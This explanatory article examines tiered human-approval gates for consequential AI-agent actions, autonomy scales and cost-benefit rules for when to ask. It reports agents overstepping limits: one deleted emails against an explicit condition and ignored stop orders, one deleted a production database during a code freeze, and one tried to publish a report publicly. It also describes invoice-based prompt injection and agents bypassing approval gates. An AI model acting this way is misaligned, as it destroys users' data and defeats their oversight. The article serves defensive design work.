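# Tiers of human approval for consequential actions by AI agents

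## What does it mean for a person to sign off on an AI agent's action?

Human approval is a safeguard in which software holds back an AI agent's action until a person consents to it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools that change things outside the conversation. It may pay a bill, send a message, delete files or reconfigure a server, usually without anyone dictating each step. Approval matters most for consequential actions, where a mistake would cause harm that is large, is hard to undo or falls on other people. Designers often rank these actions and require stricter consent for the more serious ones. Such rankings work only if the agent actually waits for consent, which did not happen in a widely reported case from early 2026.

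### The inbox deletions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whose title at Meta was director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), asked an AI agent to go through an email inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. In her first-hand account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway. Her screenshot shows it running terminal commands, one labelled "Nuclear option", to trash every older message that was not on a keep list. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm Yue sent three messages ordering it to stop, but the commands kept coming. She ran to the computer and killed the agent's processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed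 OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue thought the real inbox was too big. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When a session nears that limit, the software replaces the history with a summary and continues from there, a step called compaction. The summary left out her condition, though she wasn't certain that this fully explained what happened. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, and wondered whether she had missed one.

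Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation to test whether compaction could do this. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything without the user's approval. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), software summarised it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before the summary, but it deleted some after the summary in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the user's condition in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

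So Yue's explanation holds up well. But when the researchers repeated the condition in the first message after the summary, where the agent could hardly miss it, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so forgetting was most of the problem but not all of it. The experiment used only one model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, and stronger models may well follow such conditions more reliably.

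The obvious fix is to save the user's condition in a file. VelvetShark's guide to OpenClaw's memory attributes Yue's loss to an instruction that existed only in the conversation. In the apology it generated afterwards, the agent reported having saved a "hard rule" to memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. A rule in a file survives compaction, but the model may still not follow it. Wang and colleagues tried a more careful version, in which a second, small model picks the user's conditions out of the conversation and attaches them to every summary. Compliance on their test questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, which is a large gain but still not reliable enough to protect something like a production database.

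*System prompt*, a page of OpenClaw's manual, describes the safety text that the model receives as advisory, meaning that it guides behaviour but does not enforce policy. For enforcement, the page points to other parts of the software, including approval gates.

### How an approval gate works

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it act, developers give it descriptions of tools it can call. In a tool call, the model outputs a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the delete-email tool and the number of a message. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a system that combines language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools.

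The model, then, never deletes an email. It asks a program to, and between the asking and the deleting there is room for a check. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a check as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, receives every request and then forwards it, blocks it or puts it to the user. An approval gate is a point of this sort, enforced by software, at which an action waits until an authorised person decides. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* sets out one in detail, for commands that the agent wants to run on a computer:

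1. The agent proposes. The model outputs a request to run a particular command.
2. Software compares the request with the standing rules, which are permissions set in advance (allow, ask or never) for a whole class of actions. Some commands run at once and some fail at once. The rest go to a person.
3. Software holds the command and shows a request on the person's screen, with the full command, the folder and the machine it would run on. For a payment the request can show the exact amount, the currency and the payee; for a message, the number of recipients.
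4. The person allows the command once, allows it from now on, or refuses. On a Mac the Return key alone does not approve, which guards against a stray keystroke. If nobody answers in time, the default is refusal.
5. Software checks the command again and runs it, or reports the refusal to the agent. If the program that the command calls has changed since the approval, the run fails.

A person's approval covers one exact action, and neither the agent nor anyone else can substitute another after the person approves it. Choosing "Allow from now on" approves much more, because it turns a single decision into a standing rule. OpenClaw limits the risk by restricting that rule to the same command in the same folder.

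This kind of gate doesn't depend on what the model remembers. Even if compaction erased everything Yue typed, a held command would still wait for approval. The deletions in her screenshot ran as terminal commands, so the gate would have held the first one if asking had been switched on. But asking is off by default for commands on the user's own machine, so a user may be relying only on a typed instruction even though the product has a gate.

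The agent also must not be able to bypass the approval gate. An agent that can edit its own settings could turn the gate off, and one that can control the mouse could click "Allow" itself. OpenClaw's settings tool blocks changes to the main approval settings. On a Mac, OpenClaw also hides approval panels from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's native mouse and keyboard input while a request is pending. The developers say these protections do not cover browser automation or other companies' automation tools on the same machine.

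Commercial products differ a good deal in how they handle user approval. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked the user by default, though both also seemed to use a second model to review some actions. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for that browser.

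### In the loop, on the loop

Approving an action beforehand is one form of human oversight. A person can also supervise while the agent works, ready to step in, or audit the record afterwards.

People usually call the first arrangement having a "human in the loop", but the phrase has several meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation the human in the loop prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that trains the model. Someone who only labels training data is therefore "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense, but has no power to stop an action. The useful sense for approval is the narrower one from the weapons debate, in which the action cannot run without the person's decision.

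A human "on the loop" supervises an action that runs unless they intervene, whereas an approval gate blocks the action until a person approves it. A veto window, a fixed period in which a person can cancel an action that will otherwise go ahead, is therefore a form of supervision, even though the decision comes before the action. Yan suggests using a veto window for actions that are easy to reverse.

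Yue meant to be in the loop, approving actions before the agent took them, but ended up on the loop, watching it act with poor means of intervening. Her three stop messages were instructions typed into the same chat as the condition that had already failed. She stopped the agent by killing its processes, which did not depend on the model following instructions.

Auditing fits neither phrase. It happens too late to prevent the action, though it can lead to repairs and better rules. Its value depends on reversibility, meaning how completely someone can restore the state of things before the action and how much effort and money that takes. Reversibility depends partly on the action and partly on the arrangements around it. For example, Gmail keeps a trashed message for 30 days, after which the deletion is final.

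### How a reviewer can go wrong

A person reviewing an agent's actions can make two errors: approving a harmful action, or blocking or delaying a harmless one, which is called a false stop. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions under review that the reviewer stops, and it means little without the number of false stops. Suppose an agent submits 200 payments, two of them fraudulent. A manager who approves them all is right 99% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. Refusing them all would raise the catch rate to 100%, but it would also block 198 legitimate payments.

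The software that decides which actions reach the reviewer can make the same errors one step earlier. Yan used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, and points out that some mistakes are worse than others. Labeling a harmless tool dangerous usually leads to an unnecessary approval request or block. If the model labels a dangerous tool harmless, the action may run without a request, so even an alert reviewer has no chance to stop it. Yan's proxy therefore sends doubtful cases to the person.

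Automation bias and approval fatigue make reviewers more likely to miss problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without looking for evidence against it, and it can affect even the first decision of the day. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that follows many approval requests, most of them harmless. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer of an AI agent is very often its user, who must keep approving requests to finish a task. This gives the user a reason to approve an action that is unrelated to its safety.

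### An agent for payments and customer records

The examples from here on are six actions by an AI agent that runs a company's supplier payments and customer database. The approver is a finance manager who did not write the agent's instructions and sees only the information in the approval requests.

| | Action | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a supplier's invoice | Nothing has changed yet, but a misreading can carry into later steps |
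| 2 | Correct a customer's address in the database | Someone restores the old entry |
| 3 | Pay a $900 invoice from a known supplier | The company asks for its money back and will probably get it |
| 4 | Email all 40,000 customers about a price change | Nobody can recall the message |
| 5 | Change the bank account to which a supplier's payments go | Easy to undo until the next payment, after which the money may be gone |
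| 6 | Delete the production database, the live one that the business runs on | Customer records vanish, and recovery depends on backups that the agent could not touch |

Actions 2 and 5 can look almost identical to software because each changes one field in one record. A check based only on which tool the agent is calling will treat them alike. Yan reports this weakness in the proxy's classifier, which uses a tool's name, description and input format but not the details of the individual call. The finance manager needs those details, especially the old and new account numbers.

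Action 1 is riskier than it looks because language models do not reliably separate the material they read from the instructions they follow. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in a document, a technique called prompt injection. An invoice with a planted line about "our new bank details" can turn action 1 into action 5. The finance manager then sees a request that looks normal and has an invoice to support it. The manager could expose the fraud by phoning the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

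## How have levels of human approval been defined?

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It proposed ten levels of machine control, at a time when many people thought of a system as either automated or not. Most later scales borrow from these levels.

### Ten levels, and the three that matter most here

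Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the levels in a simplified form that Sheridan published in 1992. In substance they are:

1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
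7. It acts by itself and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the person only when asked.
9. It acts, and the computer determines whether the person hears about it.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Level 5 is an approval gate and level 6 is a veto window, so they differ in what happens when nobody answers. Suppose an agent is set to pay an invoice while the finance manager is at lunch. At level 5, the payment waits for the manager to return and approve it. At level 6, it goes through if the window closes before the manager returns. At level 7, it goes through immediately and the manager gets a message afterwards. Inagaki likewise holds that the person keeps final authority only up to level 5.

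Level 6 can still be appropriate in some cases. Inagaki's example is a system on combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the aircraft clear. Waiting for consent would defeat the purpose, because the system is meant to help pilots who don't respond. An unpaid invoice, by contrast, can usually wait a few hours for approval.

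Approval also takes time and effort. Inagaki describes a computer simulation, run with Furukawa and Niwa, of a ruptured steam generator tube at a nuclear plant. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for the steps that shut off the coolant flow in one pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operators. Level 5, which requires approval, came first on neither measure. They did not measure how much harm an approver might prevent.

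From level 8 upwards, the levels concern whether the person ever learns of the action, rather than whether they can stop it. An agent that keeps a perfect log that nobody opens is at level 8. Some newer scales don't distinguish between these levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches the highest of its five levels to levels 8 to 10 of the old scale, so a system that answers when asked gets the same rating as one that ignores people altogether.

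### Deciding is only one of four jobs

The ten levels form a single scale, which Shneiderman calls "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) had already split the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council applied this to air traffic control. The committee favoured heavy automation for gathering and analysing information, such as radar and weather data, but wanted human controllers to make most of the decisions. It recommended more automation of decisions for low-risk functions than for high-risk ones, which is close to the idea of approval tiers.

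A person can keep the decision while automation does some of the work. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded at once to a warning that they were too close to the ground. They chose the right manoeuvre but left the speed brake extended. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract it automatically could have prevented the crash.

For AI agents, the split shows a weakness of approval gates. A gate comes between choosing an action and carrying it out, and usually leaves the first two functions entirely to the agent. In the case of the invoice with planted bank details, the finance manager has full authority over the last step but judges it from information the agent gathered. Two systems can both be at level 5 for carrying out actions but give the approver very different chances of noticing a fraud.

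### Scales made for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents on five levels by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so the same model with the same tools could operate at any level.

| Level | User's role | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The plan and the work. The agent helps on request, and any action it suggests waits for approval |
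| L2 | Collaborator | A plan shared with the agent. The user can edit it and take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Direction and feedback. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Answers when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| L5 | Observer | An emergency off-switch. Otherwise the user can only read the activity log |

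The approver comes near the top because the ranking measures how little the user takes part, and an approver takes part only when the agent asks. Agents at L1 also need the user's approval for their suggestions, so an agent's level can't be determined just from whether it has an approval step.

L4 covers different kinds of requests. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent writing a research report stops to ask for a password, and later to confirm the report's format. Neither request has much in common with asking permission to delete a database. Feng and colleagues recommend L4 for work with many lower-stakes decisions and L1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, so L4's "approver" label does not mean that an agent is safe to trust with grave actions.

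The "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent, so an L4 rating does not guarantee human approval. Feng and colleagues also use "consultant" and "collaborator" for roles of the user, whereas an older scale from Morris and colleagues (2023), which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, uses them for roles of the AI.

Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. An approval gate moves that judgement from the agent to software, but someone still has to write the rules.

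#### Capability and permission

A junior accountant may know perfectly well how to pay a supplier and still need a manager's signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. Their scheme, from July 2026, gives every system two ratings. C1 to C5 describe what it can do, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation. A1 to A5 describe what the company allows:

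- **A1:** the agent carries out a small task when a person calls it.
- **A2:** it advises, and people do the rest.
- **A3:** it carries out tasks with several steps under supervision.
- **A4:** it pursues a goal within limits fixed beforehand, and nobody approves its individual actions.
- **A5:** it makes and carries out decisions under policies that people have authorised.

A system's capability limits how much it may do without human approval, and the company then considers how much harm the system could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Zheng and colleagues rate one of the company's systems, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, C4 but allow it only A3, because a badly run repair can corrupt data that depends on it. Another system, which helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, is rated C3 but may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong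 choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

The separation is useful because a better model doesn't automatically get more freedom. The permission levels are less clearly defined. A3 requires only one of three safeguards: a person approves the action, the action is reversible, or some other measure limits the damage. An agent that asks before every payment and an agent that never asks but can undo its work could both be at A3, though on the ten-level scale they might be at levels 5 and 7. The order of the lowest levels is also odd, since an A1 agent carries out small tasks on request while an A2 agent only gives advice, so the lower level arguably allows more action.

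#### A trading agent with levels A0 to A4

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) uses the same letter with a different meaning. Its framework adjusts an agent's authority as the evidence for trusting it changes. Shajari defines the levels for a single stock-trading application and does not present them as universal. At A0 the agent only observes, and at A1 it can recommend or propose. At A2 it acts after a person approves, at A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents.

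Alongside these levels is a separate approval requirement, written H(*a*, *x*, *t*), for an action *a* with details *x* at time *t*. It has three possible values: none, human or dual. For an order worth *v* dollars, Shajari gives this example:

- H = none if *v* ≤ $20,000
- H = human if *v* > $20,000

A sample configuration adds a maximum of $30,000 per order. An agent with A3 authority could then place a $15,000 order alone, would have to wait for a person at $25,000, and could not place a $35,000 order at all. The configuration also forbids the agent to withdraw cash, change the risk policy or modify credentials. An ordinary approval is not enough to permit these actions. Someone with the right authority would first have to change what the agent may do. The software also blocks any consequential action that is not in the configuration.

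A2 and A3 overlap in practice because the A3 agent behaves like an A2 agent whenever an order exceeds $20,000. Moving from A3 to A4 adds the power to delegate, which is separate from how much approval the agent's own actions need.

Authority can also shrink while the agent is running. In a test with a simulated broker, Shajari moved the market into conditions unlike those in which the agent had been evaluated. The software cut the agent from A3 to A1, lowered its maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew permission to trade with real money. It restored the agent's authority when normal conditions returned. The model, its tools and its credentials stayed the same, so a fixed label would not have reflected the change.

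### Rating the agent or rating the action

Most disagreements between these scales are about what is rated. Feng et al. and Zheng et al. give one level to a whole agent or system. Shajari also sets a requirement for each action, so one agent can fall under several approval tiers at once.

A single rating is easy to communicate, so a buyer can compare products and a review board can make one decision about a deployment. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", for which an outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it operates. A change in the agent's tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate. Rating the whole system can also capture behavior that rating its parts would miss. Each component of ExxonMobil's data-repair system rates C3, but the combination rates C4 because the components together break a goal into steps and pursue it.

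A single rating is a problem because it has to cover both trivial and serious actions. "Approver" could describe a payments agent that asks before paying each $900 invoice or one that asks only before deleting a database, and the finance manager's job would be very different in each case.

Some evidence suggests that autonomy varies within a single project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on the development of a language model, includes 99 ratings of how independently AI could carry out different parts of the work. On a five-level scale, running experiments and deployment reached L4, while designing the model's architecture was at L2. The report concludes that a level describes a task better than a whole workflow. The ratings are judgements by contributors to one project, and they concern what AI can do rather than what it should be permitted to do. Still, if a single level describes a research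 workflow poorly, it is unlikely to suit an agent that both reads invoices and controls a production database.

When each action has its own rating, software can enforce it, and a company can tighten the rule for bank details without slowing down address corrections. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for dispatching work at mines that has three settings: suggestion, approval and automatic. Operators can choose a setting for each type of situation and each agent. The automatic setting covers only reversible actions that someone has authorised in advance, and a human dispatcher handles anything irreversible or critical to safety. This protection depends on the prototype's settings, so a careless change to them could remove it.

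Rules that apply to each action separately don't limit the total. Two $15,000 orders both pass under Shajari's $20,000 threshold, although a person would have had to approve a single order for $30,000. The sample configuration therefore also limits the agent's total exposure and daily losses. Risky combinations of different actions are harder to address. Reading customer records may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but an agent that does both can leak the records. Shajari leaves to future work the related problem of several agents whose permitted actions are unsafe in combination. A list of rules also doesn't show how many approval requests one person will receive.

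Some frameworks give the whole system a single level, but what that level allows depends on the type of action. In *AI-GRACE* (2026), an agent at level 2 needs approval for each consequential action outside the system, while at level 3 it can carry out a defined class of such actions without asking. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which adapts the levels used for driving automation, lets a system at level 3 carry out acts of low or moderate criticality. Level 4 adds highly critical acts within a bounded domain. Applying either scale requires sorting actions first, so the approval rules for actions have to come before the agent's overall level, which at best summarizes them.

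### A reference ladder

The ladder below combines these sources, none of which sets out these six steps as a single scale. It ranks actions rather than agents. The last column gives a provisional step for each of the payments agent's six actions, before any detailed rules for assigning them.

| Tier | What happens | If nobody responds | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run and log | The action runs and leaves a record | It runs | Level 8 of the ten | Read a supplier's invoice |
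| 2. Run and notify | The action runs and software tells a person | It runs | Level 7 | Correct a customer's address |
| 3. Run after a veto window | Software announces the action, then runs it unless a person cancels in time | It runs | Level 6 | Pay a $900 invoice from a known supplier |
| 4. Run after one approval | The action waits for one authorised person | It does not run | Level 5; Shajari's "human" | Email all 40,000 customers |
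| 5. Run after dual approval | The action waits until two people have each approved | It does not run | Shajari's "dual" | Change a supplier's bank account |
| 6. Never run by an agent | Software refuses, whoever approves | It does not run | Shajari's prohibited actions | Delete the production database |

The biggest change is between tiers 3 and 4. From tier 4 on, an agent can no longer treat a lack of response as approval. The tiers exclude levels 9 and 10 of the old scale, because at those levels a person might never find out what the agent did. Levels 1 to 4 still fit within tier 6. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a database can still list what the deletion would affect, and a person can then delete the database or decide not to.

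Some of the placements are easier to defend than others. Reading an invoice needs no consent, but logging it matters because an investigator can then trace a false bank account to the document that supplied it. The mass email goes to tier 4 because nobody can recall it and one person can check the text and the recipient list. An agent that pays suppliers has no routine reason to delete the production database, so a flat refusal hardly disrupts the company's work.

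The choice of tier is least certain for the $900 payment. A veto window (tier 3) suits it if the finance manager watches the queue and has enough time to react. Otherwise, tier 3 is just tier 2 with a delay. A company that has just suffered invoice fraud might prefer tier 4, at least for a while.

Dual approval for the bank account adds little protection over a single approval if both approvers look at the same forged invoice and neither phones the supplier.

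This whole agent would probably be L4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme and A3 in Zheng and colleagues'. Neither label would show whether changing a bank account requires approval from two people or from no one. The ladder does, but only if the software can distinguish a change of bank account from an address correction, which is three tiers lower.

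## Which actions should need which level of approval?

Someone has to decide which of the payments agent's actions need a finance manager's approval. Designers mostly use the same few criteria: how bad the damage could be, whether anyone can undo it, whether it affects other people, how sensitive the data is, and whether the user asked for the action. These criteria show which actions are serious, but choosing a tier also means weighing the harm an approver would prevent against the delay and effort of asking.

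### What makes an action grave

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 that combines severity with reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0 because the user can fully reverse it. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic used the scale to grade past sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, rather than to decide when the agent should ask for approval.

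*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for AI systems that write, defend and test software, treats reversibility as the most important criterion. It cites a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent broke it. The company recovered its data because the platform had kept a snapshot.

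Approving an action doesn't make it easier to undo, as Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They separate changes that people can easily undo, such as drafts and pending records, from committed ones, such as payments and final filings. Designers can sometimes turn a committed change into one that is easy to undo. For instance, an agent can prepare a payment run a day ahead, so that people have time to correct it before any money moves.

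An action can also be harmful without destroying anything. Yan classifies tools by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the effects reach beyond the user's environment to other people, money or the physical world. Reading a bank record changes nothing, but it exposes financial information. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists four kinds of action that the company's automated reviewer should block, and only one is destructive. The others are sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, and weakening security in a broad or lasting way.

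A request from the user can justify some of these risks. Under the review policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low- and medium-risk actions by its coding agent Codex can proceed, while high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user. The policy denies critical-risk actions outright. A request may also cover steps the user didn't spell out. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents work with people, counts asking permission for each routine step of an already authorised task as unnecessary friction. "Pay this month's invoices" reasonably covers a $900 invoice from a known supplier, but not sending the money to a new bank account.

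*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds the criterion of whether an attacker can shape the information behind an action. The invoice with planted bank details is an example, and the instructions in it don't count as a request from the user.

### The same action in a different place

Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one can be a leak, so Anthropic has its reviewer check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs. A rule that allowed all uploads would have permitted what Claude tried in one case inside the company, when it failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

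The level of approval an action needs also depends on the state of the system. A command that discards unsaved changes is harmless if there are none, so Anthropic's reviewer checks what the command would discard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lets an agent disconnect a production computer without human approval only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) argues for judging each action individually instead of applying one rule to a whole category of tools. Its system decides whether to execute, ask or refuse. It asks about acceptable actions when the user's intention or the target is unclear, and refuses actions that would be unacceptable whatever the user intended. The paper also varies the user's attitude to risk, so the right decision may differ between cautious and permissive users. Adjusting for that attitude makes sense for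 a person's own files, but it is harder to justify for actions that affect others, since a relaxed finance manager can't accept risks on behalf of 40,000 customers.

More detailed rules also take more work to maintain. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), software checks the prohibitions first and the permissions second, so an action nobody anticipated goes to a person by default.

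### When asking pays

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent should ask for approval if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Software can enforce this simple rule fairly easily, but the rule treats a two-line email the same as a message to every customer, because neither can be unsent.

A more precise rule compares the expected results of asking and not asking. It needs six quantities:

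- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action runs.
- *d* is the reviewer's catch rate.
- *f* is the false-stop rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops.
- *B* is the value of a harmless action that runs.
- *c* is the cost of asking.

If nobody reviews the action, its expected value is (1 − *p*)·*B* − *p*·*L*. With a reviewer, some harmful actions still get through and some harmless ones don't, so the expected value is (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*)·*B* − *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L* − *c*. The second is larger, and asking pays, when:

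*p*·*d*·*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*

The left side is the expected loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the burden of asking plus the value of the good actions that the reviewer mistakenly stops.

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (*p* = 0.001), asking costs $2, the reviewer stops 1% of harmless actions, and each harmless action is worth $20. The right side then comes to about $2.20.

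| Loss if a harmful action runs | Expected loss without review | Catch rate above which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | $0.90 | None: even a perfect reviewer costs too much |
| $10,000 | $10 | About 0.22 |
| $50,000 | $50 | About 0.04 |

On these numbers, a veto window or a notification makes more sense for the $900 invoice than requiring approval. But suppose the company has just suffered an invoice fraud and now thinks one invoice in a hundred is false. The expected loss rises to $9, and requiring approval is worthwhile if the manager would catch at least about a quarter of the false invoices.

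Companies will usually have to estimate these quantities from little evidence. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven, or about 1%. A denied action isn't necessarily harmful, so this rate is only a rough guide to *p*.

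Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests. If nearly all the requests are harmless, the false-stop rate *f* can't be much higher than 3%. Raising *f* from 1% to 3% in the example changes the required catch rates only to about 0.26 and 0.05. A tenfold mistake in *p* or *L* matters far more because it changes those rates about tenfold.

Asking for approval takes effort from the reviewer and delays the agent, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts both as downsides. A manager may need only ten seconds to approve a payment, but if the request arrives just before lunch, the agent could wait an hour.

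*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) shows how much the cost of asking a person can affect whether a robot should ask. After a failure, the robot can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person, who gives a correct answer 80% of the time. A wrong repair costs 10 units. If a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than an 82% chance of being right. The threshold falls to 59% at a cost of 3 units and 24% at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

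All such calculations depend on accurate probabilities. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses Chow's rule (1970), an older relative of the asking rule, to decide when a system should withhold an answer. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. That works only if answers rated 90% likely are right about 90% of the time. An agent's own estimate of *p* is similarly suspect, since an agent fooled by a forged invoice may be quite confident.

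Assumptions about how bad each kind of error is can also largely determine which actions need approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested an automated guard on 125 mostly difficult coding actions. Turan counted letting the worst kind of action through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and with that weighting the best policy was to ask for approval of almost every action. Turan notes that a smaller ratio would have changed this result.

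### When one approval is not enough

Asking for approval still leaves an expected loss of *p*·(1 − *d*)·*L*, which can be large even when asking is worthwhile. In the $50,000 example, the expected loss without review is $50. With a catch rate of 0.136, which Anthropic measured among paid testers reviewing dangerous commands, review costs about $2.20 and prevents $6.80 of that loss. Asking is therefore worthwhile, but an expected loss of $43.20 remains.

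The company's third option is to forbid the action. A harmless action is worth only $20 in this example, so running it after approval has an expected value of about −$25, compared with zero for not running it. Approval is better than forbidding the action only if the reviewer catches at least about 64% of harmful actions.

Prohibiting an action also has drawbacks, because someone may still need the work done, and a person doing it by hand can make mistakes too. For example, Anthropic's automated reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave the mode that uses the reviewer or run the command themselves.

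Dual approval helps if the second reviewer catches harmful actions that the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch 13.6% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss about 75% (0.864 × 0.864), so together they catch about 25%. In the $50,000 example, that still leaves an expected loss of about $37, and prohibition remains the better choice. Under the same assumption of independence, two reviewers who each catch 80% would together catch 96%.

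Two weak reviewers' errors probably won't be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams of programmers made correlated mistakes. One explanation is that some problems are hard for everybody. If the second reviewer catches only 5% of what the first misses, their combined catch rate is about 0.18, rather than the 0.25 expected if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting faults to test whether two checkers fail independently.

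### How consistently can anyone sort actions?

People agree well on what a tool does. Yan had three people label 120 tools using each tool's name, description and input format. Agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for data sensitivity and outside effects, on scales where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A language model did less well. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine its instructions, it matched the people's exact set of action labels 69% of the time and their main action 90% of the time. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary selection.

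The errors could still undermine a strict rule. Yan simulated rules that never allowed a given type of action, and the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that such rules should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person only reduced this to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels from one run to another. A company with only a few dozen tools could avoid much of this by having people label them once.

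Judging risk produced more disagreement. Turan used language models to simulate a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on compliance. The simulated reviewers sorted the 125 coding actions into safe, needing approval, or blocked. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45.

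The two studies involved different judgements. Yan's labellers could usually tell from a description whether a tool deletes files. Turan's reviewers had to decide how much risk was acceptable, and they could disagree about that even when they understood the command. Turan also built in some of the disagreement by choosing mostly hard cases and giving the simulated reviewers conflicting attitudes, so real colleagues might agree more often.

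There is some evidence that people can rate the risk of agents' actions consistently. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), repeated human ratings of risk on a four-point scale matched exactly 91.5% of the time. However, the raters judged tool calls that had already run, and the figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if most of the calls were plainly harmless.

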